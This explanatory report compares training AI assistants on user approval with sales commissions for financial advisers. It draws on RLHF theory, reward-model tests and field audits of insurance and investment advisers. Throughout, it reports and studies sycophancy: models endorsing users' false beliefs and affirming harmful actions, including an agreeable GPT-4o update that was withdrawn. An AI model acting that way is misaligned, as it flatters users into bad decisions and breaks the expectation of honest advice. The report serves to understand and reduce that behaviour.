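# User approval as a training signal for AI assistants, compared with sales commissions for financial advisers

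## What is being compared?

AI assistants are conversational systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Their developers train them partly on people's reactions to their answers, and consider reactions again when deciding which version to release. These reactions include thumbs-up ratings, time spent chatting and whether a user comes back. Assistants also tend to side with the person they are talking to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

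One way to explain the effect of training an AI assistant on user approval is to compare the assistant to a financial adviser on commission. The adviser earns money when the client buys, and so has a reason to say whatever leads to a purchase. On this view, training on approval similarly pushes an assistant towards saying whatever users like to hear. Researchers and regulators have dealt with commissions for a long time, so if the two cases are closely alike, existing evidence and remedies could help with the newer problem. If they are only loosely alike, those remedies may do little for assistants.

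### Commissions and the agency problem

A commission is a payment to an adviser that depends on the client buying a product. Suppose a client has $100,000 and asks what to do with it. The adviser can sell an annuity, an insurance contract that pays an income later, on which the insurer pays a 5% commission. The adviser earns $5,000 if the client buys the annuity, but nothing for the same work if the client pays off a mortgage instead. The $5,000 doesn't depend on whether the annuity suits the client.

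Commission can distort advice in two ways. One is steering, where the adviser moves the client towards the product that pays, whatever the client first wanted. The other is catering, where the adviser agrees with what the client already believes in order to keep the client or close the sale. A former US Treasury official, writing in the finance newsletter Open Banker, described a case in which a sales role limited advice. The official was weighing up a loan when a "financial advisor" from a life insurance company rang to offer a check-up. After fifteen minutes it was clear that the caller could only advise on buying more life insurance.

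Commissions are one of many conflicts of interest in financial advice. *Staff Bulletin* (2022), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defines a conflict of interest as an interest that might incline a professional, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. According to the bulletin, all brokers and investment advisers have some conflicts by that standard. The sources it lists include sales contests, quotas, fees that rise with the client's assets, and loans that a firm forgives when an adviser meets a target for keeping clients. Replacing one form of pay with another creates a different incentive. Kiplinger's *The Truth About 'Top Producers'* describes how fees set as a percentage of assets gave advisers a new reason to gather as many assets as they could.

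Economists call the general pattern a principal–agent problem, or agency problem. One person, the principal, hands decisions to another, the agent, who knows more and may want something different. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of this problem into three, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates. The principal spends money on monitoring the agent, and the agent spends money on giving assurances, called bonding. The third cost is the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

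Different interests alone do not create an agency problem. If a client could see and judge everything an adviser did, the right contract could bring the adviser into line. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still inadvertently act against the principal's wishes when the two have different information. An agency problem can therefore arise even when the agent, such as an AI assistant, is not selfish.

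### How companies train an assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then show it examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this step as fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

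People then read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. They cannot judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

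An assistant can learn to agree with people without being instructed to. If the people comparing responses tend to prefer agreeable ones, the reward model learns that preference too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this tendency in existing comparison data, where responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

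User approval is only one part of the training signal. OpenAI's reward signals also cover whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour. This mix resembles a salary plus commission, and much depends on the proportions, which companies seldom publish.

The company then tests a finished candidate on live users in an A/B test. A small group gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users' reactions can therefore be used twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to release one version over another. OpenAI used them in both ways for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

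### What the signals measure

An approval signal is any measure of users' reactions that a company uses to train or select a model. Ratings record whether someone liked an answer. Engagement is how much a person uses the assistant, measured in messages or minutes. Retention is whether the person returns or keeps paying for a subscription.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent, because a short visit may mean the user got what they came for. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a return as a sign of usefulness. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it tells users, reasoning that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe. That may often be true, but retention figures don't distinguish people who renew because the assistant is flattering from those who renew because it is useful. SEC staff count rewards for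 client retention among the sources of conflicts of interest for human advisers.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) grades training signals by the conflict of interest they create for the developer. A signal that tracks real benefit to the user creates none. User satisfaction tracks benefit imperfectly, and relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the developer knows the signal is failing but does not correct it because that would reduce engagement. Lange finds a full conflict of interest in engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue, because they bring the developer's own interest into decisions about how the system treats people.

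### Agreement and sycophancy

Suppose a user owes money on a credit card at 22% interest and plans to clear the debt before buying any shares. If the user asks whether this is sensible and the assistant says yes, that is validation, meaning the endorsement of a user's belief, plan or self-assessment. Here the plan deserves it. Now suppose the same user plans to leave the debt alone and put the spare cash into a crypto coin that a friend expects to double. Endorsing this plan would be sycophancy, meaning validation where the case called for correction, qualification or resistance. Fortune (2026) invented a similar example, in which a chatbot congratulates an investor called Jeff on understanding the market and urges a bet on a coin.

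The assistant's reply could be word for word the same in both cases, so counting how often an assistant agrees cannot measure sycophancy. Someone also has to judge the plan. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is before grading the response. In a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic says it looked for willingness to push back and for praise in proportion to an idea's merit.

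Disagreement can be sycophantic too. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant replies that they did nothing wrong. The reply contradicts the user's stated belief but still tells them what they hoped to hear. The researchers call this social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of a person's actions, perspective or self-image. Studies differ in which kind of sycophancy they measure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists definitions that range from accepting false facts to failing to question how a user frames a situation, so two studies of "sycophancy" may have tested different behaviour. A thumbs-up rating doesn't show which of these behaviours, if any, the user was approving.

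### The counterparts

| Financial advice | AI assistance | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Client | User | Mostly: both rely on advice they cannot easily check |
| Adviser | Model | **Doubtful:** the model draws no pay and has no career to protect |
| Adviser's firm | AI company | Mostly: both want revenue and both set the incentives |
| Commission | Approval signal | **Doubtful:** a commission rewards an adviser, while a training signal alters the model itself |
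| Sale | Rating or return visit | **Doubtful:** a rating brings in no money directly, and the user may buy nothing |

The adviser and the model are the most awkward pair to compare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent "has no interests of its own", which removes the classical cause of agency problems. The same work names a substitute cause, the gap between the objective someone wrote down and the one they intended. A system told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved without any selfish motive. Penalties do not transfer well from advisers to models either. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, points out in IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* that AI cannot suffer for its mistakes as much as a human adviser can.

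The comparison between the advisory firm and the AI company fits better. SEC staff warn firms that the formula for an adviser's pay can pass the firm's conflicts of interest on to the adviser. A reward signal can similarly pass a company's interest in retaining users on to a model. It is harder to establish whether companies do this on purpose. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists as open questions whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages, and whether any company has tested how sycophantic versions affect retention compared with plainer ones.

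A commission is also an external incentive, so if a firm abolishes commissions on Friday, the same adviser can give different advice on Monday. Removing the approval signal from a finished model changes nothing, because training has already changed the model itself. The company has to retrain the model or correct it in some other way.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) observes that a general-purpose assistant comparing several brands has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue. The company that runs the assistant may acquire such a reason, though, and OpenAI has written of extending its business to commerce and advertising. It is also uncertain how reliably users reward sycophancy. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers higher than non-sycophantic ones, but those in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) and *AI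 Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not prefer more sycophancy than an ordinary assistant already shows.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who compare the two arrangements may be making the weak claim that both reward telling people what they want to hear. Or they may be making the strong claim that both work by the same mechanism, so the same harms should follow and the same remedies should work.

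Even the weak claim could be false. A commission rewards sales, so it rewards agreement only when agreeing leads to a sale. An adviser whose client already wants a cheap fund that pays no commission has a reason to argue. An approval signal doesn't depend on which product a user chooses in this way, and it rewards agreement only to the extent that users do. The strong claim requires everything the weak claim does, and it also requires that the doubtful rows of the table don't matter, including the difference between paying an adviser and reshaping a model.

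Most of the related literature supports something like the weak claim without mentioning commissions. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, refers to the "approval incentives created by preference feedback". Cheng and colleagues describe "perverse incentives" in which users come to rely on the models that validate them, and developers have little reason to correct a trait that users like. Many of the ChatGPT users whose comments appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) go further and believe sycophancy is a deliberate business decision. Arianna Huffington (2026), in *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*, uses courtesans as the comparison.

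Few authors compare AI assistants with financial advisers, and those who do mostly compare their duties rather than their pay. Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational systems, or the companies behind them, should be held to the fiduciary duty of an investment adviser, a legal duty to act in the client's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts. Writers on finance discuss incentives more directly. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* (July 2023), Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair, argued that a brokerage app or automated investment service creates a conflict if the firm's "optimization function" weighs the firm's interest along with the investor's. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that commissions often weaken a human adviser's duty and that software need not have the same conflict,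 but that optimising the software for clicks or time spent can bring it back.

Lange makes the most direct comparison, in order to show a difference. Lange argues that a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a commercial assistant's engagement metric is bound up with its training target, which makes it harder to insulate the assistant's behaviour from the conflict of interest. Lange places that conflict with the developer, not the model. Lange therefore accepts much of the weak claim but gives reason to doubt the part of the strong claim that concerns remedies. The contrast may be less sharp than Lange suggests, because the SEC staff's definition allows for interests that influence advisers unconsciously, and an adviser who has sold annuities for twenty years may sincerely believe that nearly everyone needs one.

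## How do commissions change what advisers tell clients?

Commissions can lead advisers to steer clients or cater to them, but only catering resembles sycophancy. An adviser who endorses a client's plan to buy last year's best fund because the client believes it will do best again is doing much the same thing as an assistant that praises a user's bad idea. Steering often requires the adviser to argue with the client. Evidence that commissions lead to bad advice therefore supports the comparison with assistants only to the extent that the bad advice came from catering.

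### When a commission biases advice

*Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) sets out a simple model of steering. A client must choose between products A and B but doesn't know which is suitable. The adviser assesses the client's circumstances and estimates the probability q that A is the better match. The adviser earns a commission f_A for selling A and f_B for selling B. An unsuitable sale also brings the adviser a penalty c, which might stand for a fine, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

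Recommending A is then worth f_A − (1 − q)c to the adviser, and recommending B is worth f_B − qc. The two are equal when q reaches this threshold:

q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2c

The adviser recommends A whenever q is above the threshold q*. If the two commissions are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the client. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A pays 1,500, B pays 500 and an unsuitable sale costs the adviser 2,000. The threshold falls to 0.25, so the adviser recommends A even to a client for whom B is almost three times as likely to be suitable. If an unsuitable sale costs 5,000, the threshold is 0.4 and the bias is much smaller. If it costs 1,000 or less, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

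In this model, the bias comes from the difference between commissions, so a commission that is the same on every product does not distort the choice between them. But B can also stand for buying nothing, which earns the adviser no commission. An adviser who depends on commission is therefore biased towards recommending a purchase, even when all products pay the same.

A commission can also improve advice by giving advisers a reason to learn about their clients. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) includes the effort this takes in its model. Suppose a specialised product suits one client in ten. Without a commission, an adviser who knows nothing about a client can recommend the ordinary product and be right nine times out of ten, so there is little reason to investigate. A moderate commission on the specialised product makes the adviser less sure which product to recommend,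 so it becomes worth learning which clients it suits. Beyond a certain point, raising the commission weakens this incentive. Once the commission is as large as the cost of an unsuitable sale, the adviser recommends the specialised product to every client without learning about any of them.

The adviser in these calculations expects the client to follow the recommendation. Real clients often have their own views and may take their money elsewhere if the adviser disputes them. Advisers cater to those views to avoid losing clients, and field experiments are needed to measure how much they do so.

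### Test clients in Boston

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) is an audit study of US financial advisers, in which trained people posed as clients with assigned beliefs and recorded the advice they got. These professional "mystery shoppers" made more than 250 visits in the Boston and Cambridge area, according to Schoar's 2015 summary for the *Middle Class Economics Forum*. Half were in their thirties and half in their early fifties, and all asked how to invest retirement savings held outside their employer's pension plan.

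The shoppers presented four kinds of portfolio, which differed in whether the client was making a mistake and in whether the adviser stood to gain from it:

- Some chased returns, meaning that they wanted to move their money into whatever had recently done well. This is a mistake that suits the adviser, since it leads to new purchases.
- Others held a lot of stock in the company they worked for. This is also a mistake, because a client whose employer fails loses a job and savings together, but it earns the adviser nothing.
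- A third group held low-fee index funds, which copy a whole market instead of trying to beat it. These clients had a textbook portfolio, and it too ran against the adviser's interest.
- The remaining clients came with cash, which pays an adviser only once the client invests it.

Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers encouraged returns-chasing and pushed actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments and charges more for doing so, even to clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. Advisers encouraged active funds in nearly 50% of the visits and index funds in 7.5%. When advisers mentioned fees at all, Schoar reports, they usually played them down. This behavior looks more like the pursuit of fees than an effort to please clients or protect their welfare. An adviser concerned only with clients' welfare would have corrected the returns-chasers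 and the holders of employer stock, and left the index investors alone, while one concerned only with pleasing people would have supported all of the first three groups.

Advisers steered the index investors without catering to them, because they argued against a sound plan that these clients already had. Their treatment of the returns-chasers is harder to classify. Advisers told these clients that their mistaken belief was right, but the belief was also profitable for the advisers, so they would have said the same thing whether they wanted to cater or to steer. Schoar says advisers seemed to exaggerate clients' misconceptions when this made expensive products easier to sell, which goes further than agreeing and suggests that the aim was the sale.

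Advisers tended to express support for the client's existing strategy at the start of a meeting and then recommend something different. Agreeing first apparently helped them win the client's confidence before suggesting a change. Someone who heard only the opening minutes would have taken them for flatterers and missed how willing they were to overrule a client.

The audit is limited as evidence about commissions in particular. Many of the advisers were paid from fees on clients' investments, which are not always commissions in the strict sense. The researchers also did not assign different kinds of pay to different advisers, so they could not observe what the same people would have said on a flat salary. In the closest comparison, advisers with a fiduciary duty were less likely than brokers to move clients out of index funds or to reinforce mistaken beliefs. That difference may be due to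 the duty, how these advisers are paid, or the sort of person who chooses that work.

### Life insurance agents in India

To judge investment advice unsuitable, researchers need to know what the right advice would have been, which is often disputed. In a test for the European Commission, covering about 1,200 visits in 27 countries, almost 60% of the advice was rated unsuitable. But recommending shares or mutual funds counted as a fault because they were considered too risky, while most economists would want many savers to hold some shares.

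In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) studied the Indian life insurance market because the right advice was clearer there. The advisers are insurance agents, who at the time each sold only one company's products. They mostly offered a choice between term insurance, which pays out only if the client dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings and costs far more.

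Buying term insurance and saving separately is much better value than buying a savings-linked policy. One popular savings-linked policy cost a 35-year-old man 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years and paid 878,000 rupees after 25 years. Term insurance with the same basic cover of 500,000 rupees cost 2,767 rupees a year. If he bought the term insurance and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, he would have about 1,320,000 rupees after 25 years, about 50% more. If he died just before the 25 years were up, his family would get more than twice as much as from the savings-linked policy.

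The adviser, however, has an incentive to recommend the savings-linked policy. One Indian bank that sold insurance capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for savings-linked policies and 25% for term policies. At those caps, the adviser would earn about 8,800 rupees on the savings-linked premium above and about 690 on the term premium. Most of the gap comes from the larger premium rather than the higher percentage.

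In roughly the first two dozen pilot visits, every adviser recommended a whole life or similar savings-linked policy. The researchers then had the test clients say that they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Still, only 9% of advisers in the pilot recommended term insurance alone. One adviser asked, "You want term: Are you planning on killing yourself?" Some told clients that they would probably live and that the premiums for term insurance would be wasted.

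In the main experiment of 557 visits, Anagol and colleagues randomly assigned clients' needs and beliefs separately. Clients scripted to need term insurance said they worried about dying early and wanted to cover that risk at an affordable cost. Those scripted to need whole life insurance said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone. Each client also said they had heard that one of the two products was good, which could match the need or contradict it. To test the effect of competition, the tip came from a friend in half of the scripts and from a rival adviser in the other half.

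The researchers did not tell the test clients the purpose of the study, required them to bring back advisers' business cards, and secretly had an insurance salesman check that they kept to their scripts. When the later experiments ended, the three remaining clients received a bonus to spend on life insurance of their choice, and all three bought term policies.

The table shows the share of visits in which the adviser recommended any term insurance, calculated from the draft's results for each group of clients.

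| | Client had heard that term was good | Client had heard that whole life was good |
|---|---|---|
| Client needed term | 25% | 14% |
| Client needed whole life | 12% | 2% |

Advisers responded to clients' stated beliefs nearly as strongly as to their actual needs. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention term insurance when a client expressed a belief in it based on something they had heard, and about 12 points more likely when the client needed it.

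The bottom row is the clearest evidence of catering. These clients needed help with saving, so whole life insurance was arguably the suitable product, and it also paid the adviser far more. Advisers therefore had both honest and selfish reasons to correct a client who had heard that term insurance was better. Yet when clients expressed this mistaken belief, the share of recommendations that included term insurance rose from 2% to 12%. Steering cannot explain the increase, because term insurance paid advisers less.

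Steering nevertheless accounts for most of the bad advice. Advisers recommended no term insurance to about three-quarters of the clients who needed it and had heard good things about it. Among all clients who needed term insurance, advisers recommended only term to 5% and only whole life to 74%. When advisers did respond to a client's belief, they usually recommended term in addition to whole life rather than instead of it, a combination of little use to someone who just wants cheap cover.

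Some of what looks like catering may have been advisers trying to work out what the client wanted. A client who mentions hearing good things about term insurance may be giving a clue about what they need, and a conscientious adviser would take that into account. Anagol and colleagues reply that advisers should then have given the remark less weight when it contradicted the stated need, and they found no significant difference. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the remark had a noticeably larger effect when it agreed with the need.

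### Why an adviser would agree with a mistake

Anagol and colleagues explain their results by assuming that advisers maximise the expected revenue from a meeting, which is the commission multiplied by the chance that the client buys. An adviser can then expect to earn more by agreeing with the client even when the suitable product pays a higher commission, because the client may be much less likely to buy it.

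Suppose a client wants the wrong policy. If the adviser recommends the right one instead, there is a 30% chance of a sale with a commission of 2,000 rupees, so the expected commission is 600 rupees. If the adviser agrees with the client, there is a 60% chance of a sale with a commission of 1,500 rupees, so the expected commission is 900 rupees. The adviser can expect to earn 300 rupees more by agreeing, even though the right policy carries a higher commission. Recommending the right policy would earn the adviser more only if it led to a sale more than 45% of the time.

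The same adviser will steer the client toward another policy if the one the client wants pays only 400 rupees. Agreeing is then worth 240 rupees, so the adviser does better to argue, even at the risk of losing the client. So whether an adviser on commission flatters clients or overrules them depends on how much the clients' preferred products pay and how firmly the clients hold their views.

The real commissions in India were much further apart than those in the example. Whole life insurance paid the adviser about 8,800 rupees and term insurance paid 690, so agreeing to sell term insurance alone would earn the adviser more on average only if it made a sale nearly 13 times as likely. This may be why so few advisers recommended term insurance by itself. An adviser who adds a small term policy to a large whole life policy can acknowledge the client's belief and keep most of the commission.

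The amounts advisers proposed also fit this account. Advisers recommended more cover to clients who said they believed in term insurance or needed it, but the recommended premiums hardly changed. The test clients reported that advisers typically estimated how much the client could afford to pay each month before asking how much cover the family needed. In the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) conclude that advisers appear to focus on maximising premiums, and therefore commissions, although a follow-up survey also pointed to advisers' limited knowledge of the products.

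The experiments did not measure the chances of a sale directly, since the test clients came for recommendations and not to buy. They show that advisers on commission cater to mistaken beliefs. Salaried advisers may also do so to avoid an argument, but the experiments cannot show how much less they would do it, because every adviser in the study worked for commission.

### Clients who expect impartial advice

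The harm a commission does also depends on whether the client suspects it. Economists distinguish wary clients, who assume the adviser has an incentive and give the advice less weight, from naive clients, who take the advice at face value. Many clients seem to be naive. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 people in Europe who had recently bought investment products. More than half thought the advice they received was completely independent, and only a minority believed their adviser earned a commission or bonus on the sale.

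In the model, naive clients change how the whole market charges for advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adviser charges a consultation fee and also earns a commission if the client buys. A naive client thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser will recommend the product. If the adviser cuts the fee by 100 and the seller raises the price by 200, the client sees no difference, because half of 200 is 100. But the adviser is biased and will recommend the product 80% of the time. The client saves 100 on the fee but pays an extra 160 on average, so the adviser and the seller together gain 60.

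When clients are trusting, sellers can keep lowering the fee for advice and raising the price of the product until the fee reaches zero. The higher price also makes it worthwhile for the seller to pay a larger commission, which biases the advice further. This is how Inderst and Ottaviani explain why so much financial advice appears to be free. Competition doesn't solve the problem, because an honest rival who charges openly for advice looks more expensive to the clients who would benefit from it. When clients are wary, sellers have less to exploit, and commissions can be useful because they give advisers a reason to investigate what a client needs.

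Another Indian experiment tested whether knowledgeable clients get better advice. In 217 visits, Anagol and colleagues had some test clients say that they had shopped around and knew the main types of policy, while others said that they didn't understand life insurance very well. All of them said they needed as much cover as possible and no investment. Advisers included term insurance in 27% of their recommendations to the knowledgeable clients and 18% of those to the others. This difference is only weakly significant, and advisers were not significantly more likely to recommend term insurance alone to the knowledgeable clients.

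Advisers may have decided that false claims would not persuade a client who could recognize them. They may equally have guessed that a client who knew the products would want term insurance, and recommended it because they expected it to sell. In that case, they were again catering to the client's view, which this time was correct.

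## How does a preference for agreement become a habit of agreeing?

An adviser on commission can judge, client by client, whether agreeing is likely to lead to a sale. An assistant can pick up a habit of agreeing without making that judgement, because training changes how likely it is to give each kind of answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training with a reward model built from people's comparisons. The researchers count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief the user has stated or implied, for example that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising.

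### From comparisons to scores

Raters choose between pairs of answers, but training needs a score for each answer on its own. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, or rewards:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. Solving for the difference gives

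r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

In an invented example, raters see many pairs of answers in which one agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, and they prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of pairs. The reward gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Only differences in reward matter, so the correction can have a reward of 0 and the agreeing answer 0.49. Real raters do not always favor agreement overall.

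Raters can favour agreement without favouring either side of a debate. They might prefer answers that tell supporters of rent control that it works and answers that tell opponents that it fails. A company could balance its data between the two sides and still train a reward model that favours answers that match what the user already thinks.

### From scores to behaviour

Training doesn't simply make the model give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers usually want to keep most of what the model has already learned, so they reward high scores but also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training strikes this balance perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

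(original probability) × e^(β × reward)

The number β is the optimization pressure. At β = 0 the model doesn't change, and a larger β makes it favour high-scoring answers more.

Suppose the original model agreed with false beliefs 40% of the time, or odds of 40 to 60. With a reward gap of 0.49, each unit of β multiplies those odds by 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63. At β = 2 the odds are 2.66 times as high and the model agrees 64% of the time. At β = 5 it agrees just over 88% of the time.

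In training, a slight preference for agreement can become a near-universal habit if the pressure is high enough. The raters preferred agreement in only 62% of pairs, but at β = 5 the model agrees far more consistently than that. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of steering, by contrast, a small difference between two commissions shifts the adviser's threshold only slightly.

Real answers vary in more than whether they agree, and some agreeing answers score much better than others. Shapira and colleagues therefore state the result in a more general form. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

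change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the original model's answers, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So sycophancy rises exactly when agreement goes with a high exponential weight among the answers the original model would have given. Because A is only ever 0 or 1, the same result can be written as

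change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of the rest.

When the pressure is weak (β is small), e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change in sycophancy is approximately β × p(1 − p) × (the difference in average reward). Sycophancy then rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. In the example, β = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.49, a rise of about 1.2 percentage points.

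### When agreement stays rare or falls

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the original model rarely agrees with false beliefs, so training has little agreement to amplify. It is also small when the model nearly always agrees, since the rate cannot go much higher. The table extends the invented example to a model that starts at a rate of 1%, and to raters who prefer the correction in 62% of pairs.

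| Original rate of agreement | Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Agreement, 62% of pairs | 52.1% | 64.0% | 88.5% |
| 1% | Agreement, 62% of pairs | 1.6% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| 40% | Correction, 62% of pairs | 29.0% | 20.0% | 5.5% |

Shapira and colleagues say that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively immune to the effect. In the second row, however, a rate of 1% rises to more than 10% at β = 5, which suggests that strong pressure weakens this protection. Only a model that never agrees is completely safe, because zero times any weight is still zero.

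In the third row, the same process reduces sycophancy. Training on human preferences has no built-in tendency to produce flattery, and if raters reward correction, stronger training on their ratings produces more correction.

The direction can also change as the pressure increases, because the exponential weight gives rare, very high-scoring answers a lot of influence. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. At β = 0.1, a model that started at 40% agrees about 41% of the time. At β = 1, the rate drops to about 10% because the few excellent corrections now outweigh all the other answers. The reverse can happen too, if a few extremely flattering answers score higher than any correction.

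How often raters prefer agreement also doesn't determine whether training increases sycophancy. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are harmless and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in about 54% of pairs. But the Bradley–Terry model scores the dangerous answers about 4.6 below corrections, which pulls the average score for agreeing answers below that for corrections. Weak training pressure would then make the assistant slightly less sycophantic, even though raters usually preferred agreement.

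### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. In each prompt, the user asked a factual question and either added a wrong guess or challenged the assistant's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

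The three reward models usually gave higher average scores to answers that corrected the user's mistake, but on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that repeated the mistake scored higher. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three models, even though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers got the two sets of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They acknowledge that this may have changed the style as well as the content. A reward model could therefore give the supportive answers higher scores just because their prose is warmer and more confident. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves no factual error to correct.

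In a second test, the researchers checked whether the gap in scores predicts how answers change under stronger selection for high scores. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N strengthens the selection without retraining the model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the other prompts.

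This supports the theory, but the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, so one that favored agreement was always likely to pick agreeable answers. The test was still not circular, because a different language model had written the answers used to measure the gap. It shows that a reward model's preference for agreement on a given prompt carries over from one language model's answers to another's.

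A separate experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested the effect by training models, with an AI judge in place of human raters. The researchers asked an AI to turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into marking schemes. Some of the schemes rewarded agreement, although the researchers had written no instruction to reward sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness, for example, gave credit to answers that "validate their views". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on a scheme that emphasised it and another on a scheme that emphasised its opposite.

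After 10 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps and 2.95 points after 1,000, when the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and their counterparts 36.9%. The steady growth fits the idea that training amplifies a bias in the reward. But the effect is much smaller than in the invented example, even though the researchers picked the values because they were likely to produce it.

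### What the idealized model leaves out

The formulas assume a reward model that has learned from unlimited comparisons and a training procedure that finds exactly the right balance between reward and staying close to the original model. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training stops early or teaches the model shortcuts that earn a high score without pleasing anyone. Human choices may not even fit a single scale of scores. If raters tend to prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where such a mismatch reverses the predicted direction.

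The theory also doesn't explain why the original model agreed with false beliefs 40% of the time, only how that rate could rise to 64%. The starting rate may matter more than anything preference training adds.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Its three tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, siding with the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

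Some of this follows from the formula. After learning from example answers, the models already sided with users' opinions about 80 to 92% of the time, which left limited room for an increase. In the invented example, a model that started at 92% would reach only 97% at β = 2. But lack of room cannot explain the results on maths and medical questions, where the models gave up correct answers in roughly 50 to 60% of cases. Preference training reduced that rate in two models and raised it in the third. Raters may reward accuracy more reliably on factual questions, in which case the reward gap would favour correction.

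OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final round of training that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. That round doesn't use human preferences, so approval signals are not the only cause of sycophancy.

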